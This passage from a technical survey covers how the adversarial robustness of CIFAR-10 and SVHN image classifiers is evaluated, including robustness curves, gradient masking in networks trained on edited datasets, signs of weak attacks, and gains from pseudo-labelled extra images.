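Dong and colleagues compared 16 models and found that the robustness curves of TRADES and the adversarial training of Mądry's group cross. TRADES was more accurate at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. In the usual units these budgets are about 13/255 and 38/255, both well above the standard 8/255, and a perturbation of 38/255 can badly damage a CIFAR-10 image. A crossing there matters much less than one between 1/255 and 8/255. Croce and colleagues also objected that in a few cases this benchmark reported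 higher robustness than the models' original papers, which may mean its attacks were too weak. Weak attacks make a full curve as unreliable as a single number.

### Accuracy against attack effort

Dong and colleagues also plotted robust accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries at a fixed budget. If one model's robust accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps and another's only after 100, their worst-case accuracies are equal, but the second model takes more computation to break.

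For comparing datasets, the plot is most useful as a check on the test itself. If one model's line is still falling at the last step, the test stopped too early, and the reported gap between the models may close or reverse. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* reports that, across its vision networks, accuracy after 10 PGD steps had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the accuracy lost between 10 and 200 steps. This is a reason to check every model, since a high score under a short attack gives practically no information about how much accuracy the model will lose under a longer one.

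A flat line, on the other hand, doesn't prove that the attack has found every adversarial example. Dong's benchmark includes a model that adds random noise inside the network. NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's output scores, left it with 79.7% accuracy at 8/255 with up to 20,000 queries. The noise spoiled the estimates, so more queries would have achieved little. An attack using the network's actual gradients, averaged over the noise, cut accuracy to 23.5%.

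### The dispute over fixed budgets

RobustBench still ranks models at one budget per norm, and one good reason is that testing at more budgets takes more compute. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 queries per image at a single budget. The most robust models required the most queries because their images survived to the later attacks. Testing at ten budgets would multiply the number of queries. Risse and colleagues concede that accurate curves take a great deal of compute for large models and datasets.

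A shared budget also makes results comparable. A research group can test a new model at 8/255 and place it in a list of more than 120 earlier evaluations without rerunning any of them. Agreeing on the budget in advance stops researchers from choosing, after seeing the results, the one at which their own model looks best. The agreed budget is usually the one the models were trained for. Croce and colleagues criticise an older benchmark, DeepSec, for testing models under threat models they had not been trained for and for using excessively large perturbations.

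AutoAttack, the standard attack set, also has the advantage of including Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Every attack in the *Adversarial Frontiers* pool relies on gradients, and the paper acknowledges that it can't faithfully evaluate models that obscure them. RobustBench also excludes some kinds of model that its attacks can't test reliably, such as those with randomized predictions, and accepts results from outside testers who find stronger attacks.

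The first of two complaints about 8/255 is that nobody has justified the number. Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for the usual budgets. Croce and colleagues do give one, that a perturbed image should keep its true label. But many budgets meet that condition, and the right size depends on the data, so their reason supports 8/255 as an acceptable budget but not as the only one worth testing.

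The second complaint is that the perturbations are too visible. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, call AutoAttack at this setting "unrealistically strong". They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, then passed the images to a simple detector that looks for unusual patterns in their spatial frequencies. AutoAttack succeeded on every image without the detector and on none with it. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which search for small perturbations, still succeeded on 53% and 43% of images with the detector.

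This evidence against the benchmark is weaker than it looks. Three of AutoAttack's four parts search for any damaging perturbation within the budget without trying to keep it small, so they leave larger traces than attacks that minimise the change. The attacker in the experiment also did not try to evade the detector. And robust accuracy measures whether a damaging perturbation exists, regardless of whether another program could detect it. The result does support looking at smaller budgets too, which a curve does automatically.

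On balance, the fixed budget works well as a common reference point, especially among models trained similarly under ℓ∞. It is unreliable as the only evidence when the models were trained in different ways or when the gap between them is small. In comparisons of datasets, the gap is often small, and the training sometimes differs.

### Reporting two curves that cross

When two models' curves cross, neither is more robust at every budget, and a fair report should include the budgets at which each one leads. Model A above is better from 1/255 to 6/255, and model B is better from there to 12/255. Whether that favours A's training data depends on which perturbation sizes matter for the intended use, and the researchers should choose that range before they see the results.

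The report should plot both curves on the same axes, from clean accuracy to the point where both are close to zero. A small table with clean accuracy, the standard budget and one budget on each side of where the curves cross lets readers compare the models with earlier work. If the researchers also report the area under each curve, they need to state the largest budget it covers and whether another reasonable limit changes the ranking.

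The crossing point is uncertain, sometimes highly so. If two curves approach each other by one percentage point per 1/255 of budget, an attack that lowers one of them by two more points moves the crossing by 2/255. When the curves are nearly parallel, even a small change in measured accuracy can move the crossing a long way. If the crossing moves between repeated training runs, the models are better described as tied over that range of budgets. Plots of accuracy against attack effort on both sides of the crossing help show whether a stronger attack would move it.

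*Adversarial Frontiers* offers a way to save computation when the curves don't cross. More queries can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old model's after 12,000, running the remaining 8,000 can't change the ranking. In the study's example, C9's curve is already below C6's at every ℓ∞ budget, so the tester can stop after a third of the queries. The ranking is certain only for that set of attacks, because the old model's curve is also an upper bound, and an adaptive attack could lower it below the new model's.

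## Training sets edited to give robustness without adversarial training

Adversarial training is slow because every weight update needs several extra gradient computations. To avoid this, researchers have edited the CIFAR-10 images with the aim of getting a robust model from standard training. In one comparison, small networks trained on the edited images had much higher robust accuracy under PGD than adversarially trained ones, but their robust accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack. The PGD results therefore ranked the training sets in the wrong order, even though every network was tested with the same images, perturbation budget and attack settings.

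### The robust-features dataset

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the vulnerability of networks to their training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two categories labelled −1 and +1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

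$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label by making a small change to the image. Standard training uses any feature that helps predict the label, so a network learns non-robust features too. Removing these features from the training images should then make standard training produce a robust model.

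Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so the researchers used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x with label y and record g(x), the activations in the network's next-to-last layer.
3. Pick another training image at random, whatever its category.
4. Alter this second image by 1,000 steps of gradient descent until its activations are close to g(x).
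5. Store the altered image with the label y, and repeat for every image in the training set.

If x shows a frog and the random image shows a truck, the altered truck image is labeled "frog". Because the starting images are random, the only features that predict the label across the whole set are the ones the robust network uses, not truck-like patterns. This relies on the paper's stated assumption that gradient descent doesn't change the other features.

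The researchers then trained new networks on the altered images with standard training and tested them on the original test set. The figures are percentages, and the robust accuracies were measured with PGD attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Standard, edited images | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
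| Standard, edited images started from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Standard, images filtered through a non-robust network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

The last row is a control in which the filter was a network with standard training. The same procedure then gave no robustness, so the gain came from the adversarially trained filter. At a budget of 0.5, training on the edited images still gave less than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Part of the shortfall comes from testing on ordinary images instead of edited ones. At a budget of 0.25, a model trained on the edited images had 77.33% robust accuracy on those images, 62.49% on test images edited the same way, and 48.27% on the ordinary test set.

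Ilyas and colleagues also checked their attack by running PGD for up to 2,500 steps, trying a different loss for 1,000 steps and searching over step sizes. Accuracy never dropped by more than two points and levelled off at 48.27%. This was a thorough check for 2019, a year before AutoAttack appeared.

In a companion experiment, the researchers perturbed each training image slightly so that a standard network classified it as a randomly chosen wrong category, then labelled the image with that category. The labels look wrong to a person. Networks trained on this set still classified 63.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. The result shows that non-robust features carry information about the categories. Because the accuracy was measured on unperturbed images, a weak attack can't have inflated it.

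### Optimising the images directly

Tsilivis and colleagues wanted to choose the training images that make a model as robust as possible. The effect of changing one training image normally appears only after a full training run, so they used kernel regression instead. Kernel regression predicts the label of a new image as a mixture of the training labels, weighted by a measure of similarity K between images. When K is the neural tangent kernel, the prediction matches that of an extremely wide network at the end of training. The trained model then has a formula, so they could compute how its errors change with each colour value of each training image.

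Their algorithm, adv-KIP, is an optimisation on two levels. Let X_S and Y_S be the training images and labels under construction, and X_T and Y_T a fresh sample of ordinary images and labels:

$$\min_{X_S,\,Y_S}\;\Big\|\,Y_T-K(X_T+\delta^{*},X_S)\,K(X_S,X_S)^{-1}\,Y_S\Big\|$$

Here δ* stands for the most damaging perturbations within the budget. In each round, PGD first perturbs the sample images to fool the current kernel model (the inner level). The algorithm then adjusts the training images, and optionally their labels, to reduce the model's errors on the perturbed sample (the outer level). It repeats this for a few hundred rounds and stops when robust accuracy on held-out images no longer improves.

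On MNIST, 5,000 optimised digits gave a kernel model 96.31% clean accuracy and 76.62% accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 40,000 optimised images gave 60.14% clean accuracy and 36.30% under PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255. The attack step inside the optimisation was essential. The older KIP algorithm, which compresses a training set without an attack step, gave almost no robustness. The optimised images still look much like the originals.

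To test whether ordinary networks become robust when they train on these images, the researchers used standard training on four convolutional designs, the smallest with three convolutional layers. They also used standard training on a robust-features set, which they rebuilt using a filter network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations to match their threat model. For comparison, they trained the same designs adversarially on the original photographs. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 under 20-step PGD and AutoAttack (AA).

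| Network | adv-KIP, PGD | adv-KIP, AA | Robust features, PGD | Robust features, AA | Adversarial training, PGD | Adversarial training, AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 67.03 | 0.00 | 52.91 | 0.00 | 31.49 | 26.18 |
| AlexNet | 49.06 | 0.89 | 25.64 | 0.02 | 24.41 | 18.95 |
| VGG11 | 53.18 | 0.27 | 34.64 | 0.40 | 24.88 | 24.09 |
| ResNet20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 7.35 | 0.00 | 39.17 | 35.35 |

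For three of the four networks, adv-KIP gives the highest accuracy under PGD, followed by the robust-features set and then adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, adversarial training is far ahead and both edited sets are near zero. The ranking also reverses on MNIST, where the small network trained on adv-KIP digits had about 97% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 0% under AutoAttack, compared with 95.82% and 88.77% for adversarial training.

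PGD used the same settings in every column, but the strength of the attack varied. On the small network, PGD overstated the robustness of the adversarially trained model by at least 5 points and that of the adv-KIP model by 67. The difference between these errors was almost twice the 35-point gap that PGD measured.

An attack stronger than AutoAttack could lower the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy of 26.18%, but not the adv-KIP result, which is already zero. The adversarially trained network would still rank higher unless the attack fooled it on every image it classifies correctly under AutoAttack.

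The PGD results alone were reason for suspicion. The three-layer network, with standard training, had 67% robust accuracy under PGD. That would have matched the best model in the early RobustBench table, a far larger network that also used extra data. The small network's relative robustness (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy) was 93%, compared with 54% for its adversarially trained version.

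The researchers chose learning rates by robust accuracy under PGD, which probably made the problem worse. If some runs resist PGD only because the gradients it uses fail to guide the attack, this rule selects those runs.

### Why the gradients disappeared

PGD is normally used to raise the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probabilities the network assigns to the categories. The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's scores is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the right category and 0 elsewhere. If the network gives the right category a probability of 0.6, that entry is −0.4, a clear signal to lower the score. If the right category's score leads every other score by 20 points, its probability is about 0.99999999. The 32-bit arithmetic that networks usually run on rounds this to exactly 1, so the entry becomes 0. With a lead of around 100 points, the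 other entries round to zero as well.

An image can be vulnerable even when the correct class has a large lead. Suppose the lead is 20 points and changes by an average of 0.3 points per unit change in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8/255 can reduce the lead by about 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.3 = 29 points. If the network is close to linear over that distance, it will misclassify the image, even though the cross-entropy gradient at the original image is almost zero.

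Tsilivis and colleagues found that networks trained on either edited set were extremely confident on nearly every test image, including those they got wrong. During training, the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on correctly classified test images and grew on misclassified ones. Under adversarial training, the loss fell on both groups, and the finished network was less confident than its accuracy warranted. The kernel model's gradients also shrank while adv-KIP was still editing the images.

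The separate parts of AutoAttack show where PGD went wrong. The figures are accuracies in percent at ℓ∞ 8/255.

| Network and training set | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, adv-KIP | 72.1 | 66.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small network, robust features | 59.2 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG11, adv-KIP | 74.9 | 48.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 9.1 |

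Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did little better than plain PGD, but with the ratio loss it fooled the small network on every image. The network's gradients were therefore usable when the attack did not pass them through cross-entropy. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also succeeded almost everywhere, so damaging perturbations existed even where the cross-entropy attacks failed to find them.

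This is gradient masking, which researchers had mostly attributed to something added to the model, such as a non-differentiable layer or random noise. In these networks, it came from the training images alone.

The cause of the overconfidence is less clear. Fitting the images to the particular attack in adv-KIP's inner level does not seem to explain it. When the researchers replaced cross-entropy with the ratio loss there, the small network again scored about 65% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. The robust-features set fails in the same way, although its construction never attacks the network that will train on it. The timing may be a clue. For the small network trained on adv-KIP images, accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, when the training loss had reached zero and further training mostly makes a network more confident. However, networks trained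 on ordinary photographs are often overconfident too, and PGD breaks them easily. The researchers leave open why optimising the images gives false robustness while adversarial training, which also relies on gradients, gives real robustness.

### What remains at smaller budgets

A score of zero at 8/255 doesn't prove that the edited sets have no effect, because an ℓ∞ perturbation of that size can have an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the largest budget that Ilyas and colleagues tested. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack disproves a defence's claim only if it stays within the claimed threat model. A fair test of Ilyas and colleagues' 2019 images therefore needs ℓ2 budgets of about 0.25 and 0.5.

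Tsilivis and colleagues ran that test on the images that the 2019 researchers released. At an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.5, VGG11 scored 47.49% under PGD but 6.94% under AutoAttack, and the other three networks scored below 1% under AutoAttack. At 64/255, or about 0.25, VGG11 scored 26.33% under AutoAttack, the small network 10.42% and ResNet20 7.21%. Networks trained on adv-KIP images scored between 0.69% (ResNet20) and 31.41% (VGG11) at the same ℓ2 budget. Halving the ℓ∞ budget to 4/255 raised accuracy much less, and no network trained on adv-KIP images exceeded 6.2%.

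Some robustness therefore remains at small budgets, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from the editing, because the researchers did not report results at those budgets for the same networks trained on ordinary photographs. They write that adv-KIP is consistently better than the robust-features set, but ResNet20 is an exception, with 0.69% for adv-KIP and 4.12% for the robust-features set at ℓ2 64/255.

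Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) report a more encouraging result in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*. They optimise the images using a real network instead of a kernel. The algorithm updates the network by one gradient step on the edited images, attacks the original photographs with PGD, and then shifts the edited images in the direction that lowers the network's loss on the attacked photographs.

They justify the idea with a small model. The label y is −1 or +1. One feature equals y with probability p, say 0.97, and d noisy features each follow a normal distribution with mean μy and standard deviation 1. With 10,000 noisy features and μ = 0.04, their average has mean 0.04y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it predicts the label almost perfectly. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.08 changes that mean to −0.04y, which flips the prediction. They prevent this by replacing the noisy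 features in the training data with a constant. A classifier trained on the edited data can rely only on the first feature, and it keeps an accuracy of p against any perturbation smaller than 1. The proof covers linear classifiers and does not show whether a deep network will behave as well.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers fine-tuned a standard ResNet-18 on each training set and measured its robust accuracy, in percent. The figures come from AutoAttack, except the two marked with an asterisk, which are PGD results reported in the 2019 paper.

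| Training images | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 6.28 | 0.02 | 9.85 | 0.04 |
| Robust-features set of 2019 | 36.36 | 14.56 | 48.20* | 21.85* |
| Adversarial examples made from a standard network | 48.21 | 17.86 | 47.05 | 21.33 |
| Optimised images | 54.74 | 26.79 | 59.52 | 27.35 |

At 2/255, training on the optimised images raises robust accuracy from 6% to 55% under a set of attacks that doesn't rely on cross-entropy alone. This is good evidence that editing the training images can give real robustness at small budgets. The ℓ2 columns mix different attacks, but this doesn't weaken the claim, because PGD, if anything, overstates the robustness of the 2019 set.

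The results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The networks had trained on ordinary photographs before training on the edited ones, so the edited set alone did not produce the model. Clean accuracy varies across the last row, from 85.10% to 87.19%, so the four figures belong to four different models and don't trace one distortion–accuracy curve. The researchers tested only budgets below 8/255. It is also unclear how much the method adds, since simply training on a standard network's adversarial examples (the table's third row) comes within 7 points of the optimised images at 2/255.

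Wu and colleagues do not include an adversarially trained network, saying that their benchmark takes a dataset as its input and that their aim is speed. On one graphics card, building the set took about two hours and fine-tuning took at most ten minutes, while they say adversarial training takes more than a day. That is a reasonable argument, but readers still need to know how much robustness they give up. In the 2019 paper, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 82.48% robust accuracy at ℓ2 0.25 under PGD, compared with 59.52% here under AutoAttack. This gives only a rough idea of the gap, because the attacks and networks differ.

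The training recipe can matter as much as the images. Under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, a fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached 14.56% robust accuracy with the released 2019 images, while the best of four other networks tested by Tsilivis and colleagues reached 4.65% with the same images. The robust accuracy reported for an edited dataset therefore depends on the network and training schedule as well as the images.

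### Two replications with larger networks

Gradient masking was severe in the small networks but not in ResNet20. PGD alone cut ResNet20's accuracy to 0.20% when trained on adv-KIP and 7.35% when trained on the robust-features set. In later replications with ResNet-50, PGD also exposed much of the weakness.

Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, repeated the 2019 experiment and obtained almost the same accuracy, 48.3%, under 1,000 steps of PGD at ℓ2 0.25. The adversarially trained model reached 82%. At ℓ2 0.5, the two models' accuracies were 20.2% and 75%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.025 (about 6/255), they were 16.8% and 54%, although this attack took only five steps.

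In the same table, the edited-data model's accuracy is listed at 21.9% under a ten-step Carlini–Wagner attack at ℓ2 0.25. A ten-step attack that is much stronger than 1,000 steps of PGD would suggest masking, but the evidence is weak. For a second edited set, built with an ℓ∞ filter, the same attack was weaker than PGD. The table also lists an accuracy of about 12% under DeepFool for both the edited-data model and the adversarially trained one, nominally at the same budget. DeepFool looks for the nearest misclassification and has no built-in limit on perturbation size, so its perturbations probably exceeded 0.25, and the Carlini–Wagner figures may have a similar problem.

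In the most recent replication, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 models with 100 steps of targeted PGD under ℓ∞ and reported these robust accuracies, in percent.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 | 14.2 |
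| Standard, robust-features images | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

At 8/255, the edited images give 2.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training gives 61.6%. At 3/255, the edited images give 42.2%, which is about half the robust accuracy of adversarial training and more than ten times that of ordinary photographs. A test at 8/255 alone would miss this advantage over ordinary photographs. The researchers did not run AutoAttack, so all these figures are looser upper bounds than they could be. The 61.6% is probably too high, because the attack had to reach one particular wrong category, which is harder than reaching any wrong category. The ranking at 8/255 is safe because the 2.0% can hardly fall much further, but the 42.2% at 3/255 needs confirmation.

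### Why robust images do not make a robust network

In the 2026 paper, Crawford and colleagues also set out to test whether "adversarial bugs" account for the lost robustness. These are adversarial examples that exploit a quirk of one trained network instead of changing a non-robust feature, so a filter that removes non-robust features might leave a network open to them.

Their test assumes that networks trained from different random starting weights learn much the same features but have different quirks. For each attacked model, they trained four more copies, measured how far a perturbation moved the copies' average prediction, and divided this by the usual distance between clean images of the two categories concerned. A value near 1 means the copies respond to the perturbed image as they would to a picture of another category, while a value near 0 means the perturbation fooled only the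 network it was made for.

At 8/255, 9.6% of the successful attacks on the model trained on robust-features images scored below 0.10, compared with 36.6% for the adversarially trained model. Most of the successful attacks on the robust-features model therefore changed features that the other copies had also learned, which contradicts the idea that bugs cause the gap.

The researchers also used the edited-data model as the filter for a second round of editing. If the model relied on robust features, the new images should have resembled the pictures whose activations they were made to match. Instead, they mostly looked like their random starting images, as happens with a non-robust filter. The researchers conclude that the non-robust features had re-emerged during standard training.

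Their explanation is that a feature depends on both the image and how a network processes it. A robust network may detect a wing by combining many small, individually fragile signals. Editing the images to contain what this network detects as a wing also puts the fragile signals into the images. Standard training doesn't push a network to combine these signals robustly, so the network can use them directly. This would also fit the results at different budgets, since a partly robust signal may withstand perturbations of 3/255 but not 8/255.

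The account is plausible, but it rests on the ensemble measure. The researchers acknowledge that this measure may fail for networks whose training runs differ a lot, and that bugs and feature changes probably lie on a continuum. The account also explains a different failure from the one in the small networks. The re-emergence of non-robust features explains why the true robust accuracy is low, while gradient masking explains why the accuracy measured with PGD was high.

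### Signs of a weak attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give the standard list of warning signs of masked gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training, from Mądry's group, was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking.

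The list includes a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, and an attack that leaves some images correct even with no limit on the perturbation. Three further signs are results that a properly working attack can't produce, or is very unlikely to:

- An attack without access to the model's gradients succeeds more often than one with access. The second attacker knows strictly more.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
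- A much larger budget barely raises the attack's success rate.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) reports numbers for several of these signs on a small sample of CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives accuracies in percent. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs at random nearby points.

| Model | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
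|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 68.0 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 61.5 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

Adversarial Interpolation has the highest accuracy by several points under PGD at 8/255, but it trails the first model by more than 22 points under AutoAttack. Doubling the perturbation budget shows that its PGD result is unreliable, because accuracy under PGD falls by 28 points for the first model and by only 3.5 for Adversarial Interpolation. PGD with an unlimited budget also leaves 4% of the images correctly classified. However, Feature Scatter passes the unlimited-budget test, and SPSA is hardly more effective than PGD against either suspicious model. A tester who ran only the unlimited-budget and SPSA checks on Feature Scatter could have accepted its 67.5% accuracy.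 Passing one check is weak evidence of robustness, especially when the gradient-free attack is short.

In an extreme example, the accuracy of a network trained against FGSM at 16/255 rose from 71.0% on clean inputs to 88.5% under FGSM at the same budget, but fell to zero under PGD. Gomes therefore treats a large gap in accuracy between one-step and many-step attacks as another warning sign.

For the edited training sets, the most revealing checks were a different loss and a gradient-free attack, each of which reduced accuracy to zero. The easiest checks revealed less. More steps would not have helped, since the 2019 model's accuracy levelled off well before 2,500 steps. Random restarts help when the search is stuck in one bad spot, but not when the loss is flat across the whole permitted region. On adv-KIP, the small network's accuracy was 67.45% under FGSM and 67.03% under 20-step PGD, so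 PGD was the stronger attack, as expected, but only slightly.

A transferred attack is another useful check when there are two models to compare. The tester makes adversarial images against the model from set A and tries them on the model from set B, then does the reverse. If images made for A fool B more often than images made directly for B, the direct attack on B is faulty. The test takes almost no extra work once the direct attacks are finished, but a failed transfer proves little, because the two models may have different weaknesses. Neither of the groups that built the edited sets reports this test.

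### When AutoAttack needs an adaptive attack

AutoAttack caught the failure of the edited sets because its designers had anticipated overconfident networks, but it can miss other failures. Testers design an adaptive attack by working out what might be stopping the existing attacks. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any evaluation, since researchers tuned the existing attacks and their default settings on older defences.

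Testing a defence with adaptive attacks can still overestimate its robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that the design of adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

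The clearest reason to use attacks beyond AutoAttack is that a model includes something other than an ordinary differentiable network. Athalye and colleagues describe three such situations and a remedy for each.

Some preprocessing steps, such as rounding colour values before the network receives them, cannot be differentiated. If the step changes images only slightly, the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and treat it as if it did nothing when computing gradients. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough for an attack that takes many iterations.

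If a model adds random noise or cropping at test time, the attacker can average the gradients over many random draws.

Some defences run a long optimisation on each image before classifying it, and the gradient through those steps vanishes or explodes. An attacker can avoid this problem by searching over a different set of variables, chosen so that the attack doesn't need the gradient of the optimisation.

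Comparisons of training sets usually use a plain network without these components. A plain network still needs an adaptive attack if a warning sign remains after AutoAttack. For example, if Square Attack breaks images on which both versions of Auto-PGD failed, the gradients are probably misleading in a way that the ratio loss doesn't fix. The tester can then check the network's confidence and the size of its gradients on correctly classified images, as Tsilivis and colleagues did to diagnose theirs, and choose a loss that avoids the problem. A surprisingly high score is also a reason to check, for example when a small network with standard training rivals the best adversarially trained models.

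Training sets built by optimisation need extra care in evaluation because an attack is used to build them. The algorithm searches for images that make this attack fail, whether the resulting model is robust or only resists that attack. Both adv-KIP and the method of Wu and colleagues use PGD in this way, so a PGD score for either is close to a training score. AutoAttack gives a more independent test. If someone optimises a future training set against AutoAttack, testing it will require an attack that was not used to build it.

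## Adding unlabelled and generated images to CIFAR-10

Researchers can also keep adversarial training and give it more images, whereas the edited sets were meant to replace it. In these studies, one model is trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and another on the same photographs plus many additional images. Researchers then test both models with the same attack on the same 10,000 test photographs, usually at ℓ∞ 8/255. This is the best-controlled kind of comparison between training sets because only the training images are meant to differ. In practice, the network, training length and attack have often changed too, and these changes account for part of the published gains.

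### Pseudo-labels

Two groups showed in 2019 that the extra images don't need human labels: Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato had also led the 2018 study of weak attacks). Both took their images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Both used much the same procedure:

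1. Train a network on the labelled photographs with standard training.
2. Let this network label the new images. Its answers are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a second network adversarially on the photographs and the pseudo-labelled images together.

Pseudo-labels work because standard training already gives accurate labels. The labelling network of Carmon and colleagues got 96.0% of the CIFAR-10 test set right, far more than any robust model of the time. Their second network used the TRADES loss, which has two parts:

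$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

The first part of the loss rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second penalises the network when a perturbation changes its predicted probabilities, whatever the right answer is, so it needs no label. The number β sets the balance between them. Uesato and colleagues argue that the second part matters more. For instance, when the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group misclassified a perturbed image, it had usually classified the clean image correctly.

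Carmon and colleagues also proved this in a simple model. Each example is x = yμ plus random noise, where y is −1 or +1 and μ is a fixed vector of d numbers. A linear classifier can estimate μ by averaging yx over the training examples. If n₀ examples are enough for reasonable clean accuracy, robust accuracy needs roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many. With ε = 0.4 and d a million times n₀, that is about 160 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the pseudo-labels are right two-thirds of the time, the average is roughly (2/3 − 1/3)μ = μ/3, plus noise that shrinks as examples are added. The classifier depends only on the direction of its estimate, and μ/3 points in the same direction as μ, so the extra examples can all be unlabelled.

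If only half of the extra images are relevant, the model needs four times as many as it would if all of them were. On CIFAR-10, the researchers mixed their selected images with random Tiny Images and found little loss in robustness when 80% were relevant, and almost no gain when none were.

Experiments with wrong labels agree with the theory. When Uesato and colleagues deliberately mislabelled half of a set of extra CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

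### Three training sets for SVHN

The cleanest experiment in either paper uses SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with about 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. Carmon and colleagues hid the labels of the extra images, replaced them with pseudo-labels, and compared three training sets. The figures are percentages under a 100-step PGD attack with ten restarts at ℓ∞ 4/255. Each is the median of three training runs, and the ± is half the difference between the best and worst runs.

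| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73K labelled | 94.7 ± 0.2 | 75.3 ± 0.4 |
| 73K labelled + 531K pseudo-labelled | 97.1 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 0.1 |
| 604K labelled | 97.5 ± 0.1 | 86.4 ± 0.2 |

The gap between the rows for 73K and 604K labelled images is 11.1 points. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels gives 10.7 of those points, and replacing the pseudo-labels with true ones gives the remaining 0.4, which measures the effect of labelling errors. Without the pseudo-label row, the table would not show whether the gain came from the extra images or from their labels.

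The design has two weaknesses. First, the pseudo-labels were wrong on only 1.6% of the extra images, so the small effect of labelling errors may not carry over to harder images. Second, every model had 98,000 updates on batches of 128 images, so the network trained on the 73K core set was trained on each image about 170 times, and the one trained on the full set about 21 times. As the CIFAR-10 experiments below show, adversarial training on a small set can overfit, so the fixed schedule may have held back the core-set model and enlarged the gap.

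Uesato and colleagues used the same logic with far fewer labels. On CIFAR-10, training on 4,000 labelled images gave 32.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255. Adding 32,000 images without labels raised this to 54.1%, and adding them with true labels raised it to 55.5%. The corresponding accuracies on SVHN, at a budget of 0.01, were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. They report that more than 95% of the improvement needs no labels, but they calculated this by dividing the accuracies themselves. Dividing the gains gives 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN, so their conclusion holds, but labels matter slightly more than they report.

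### Half a million images from the same source

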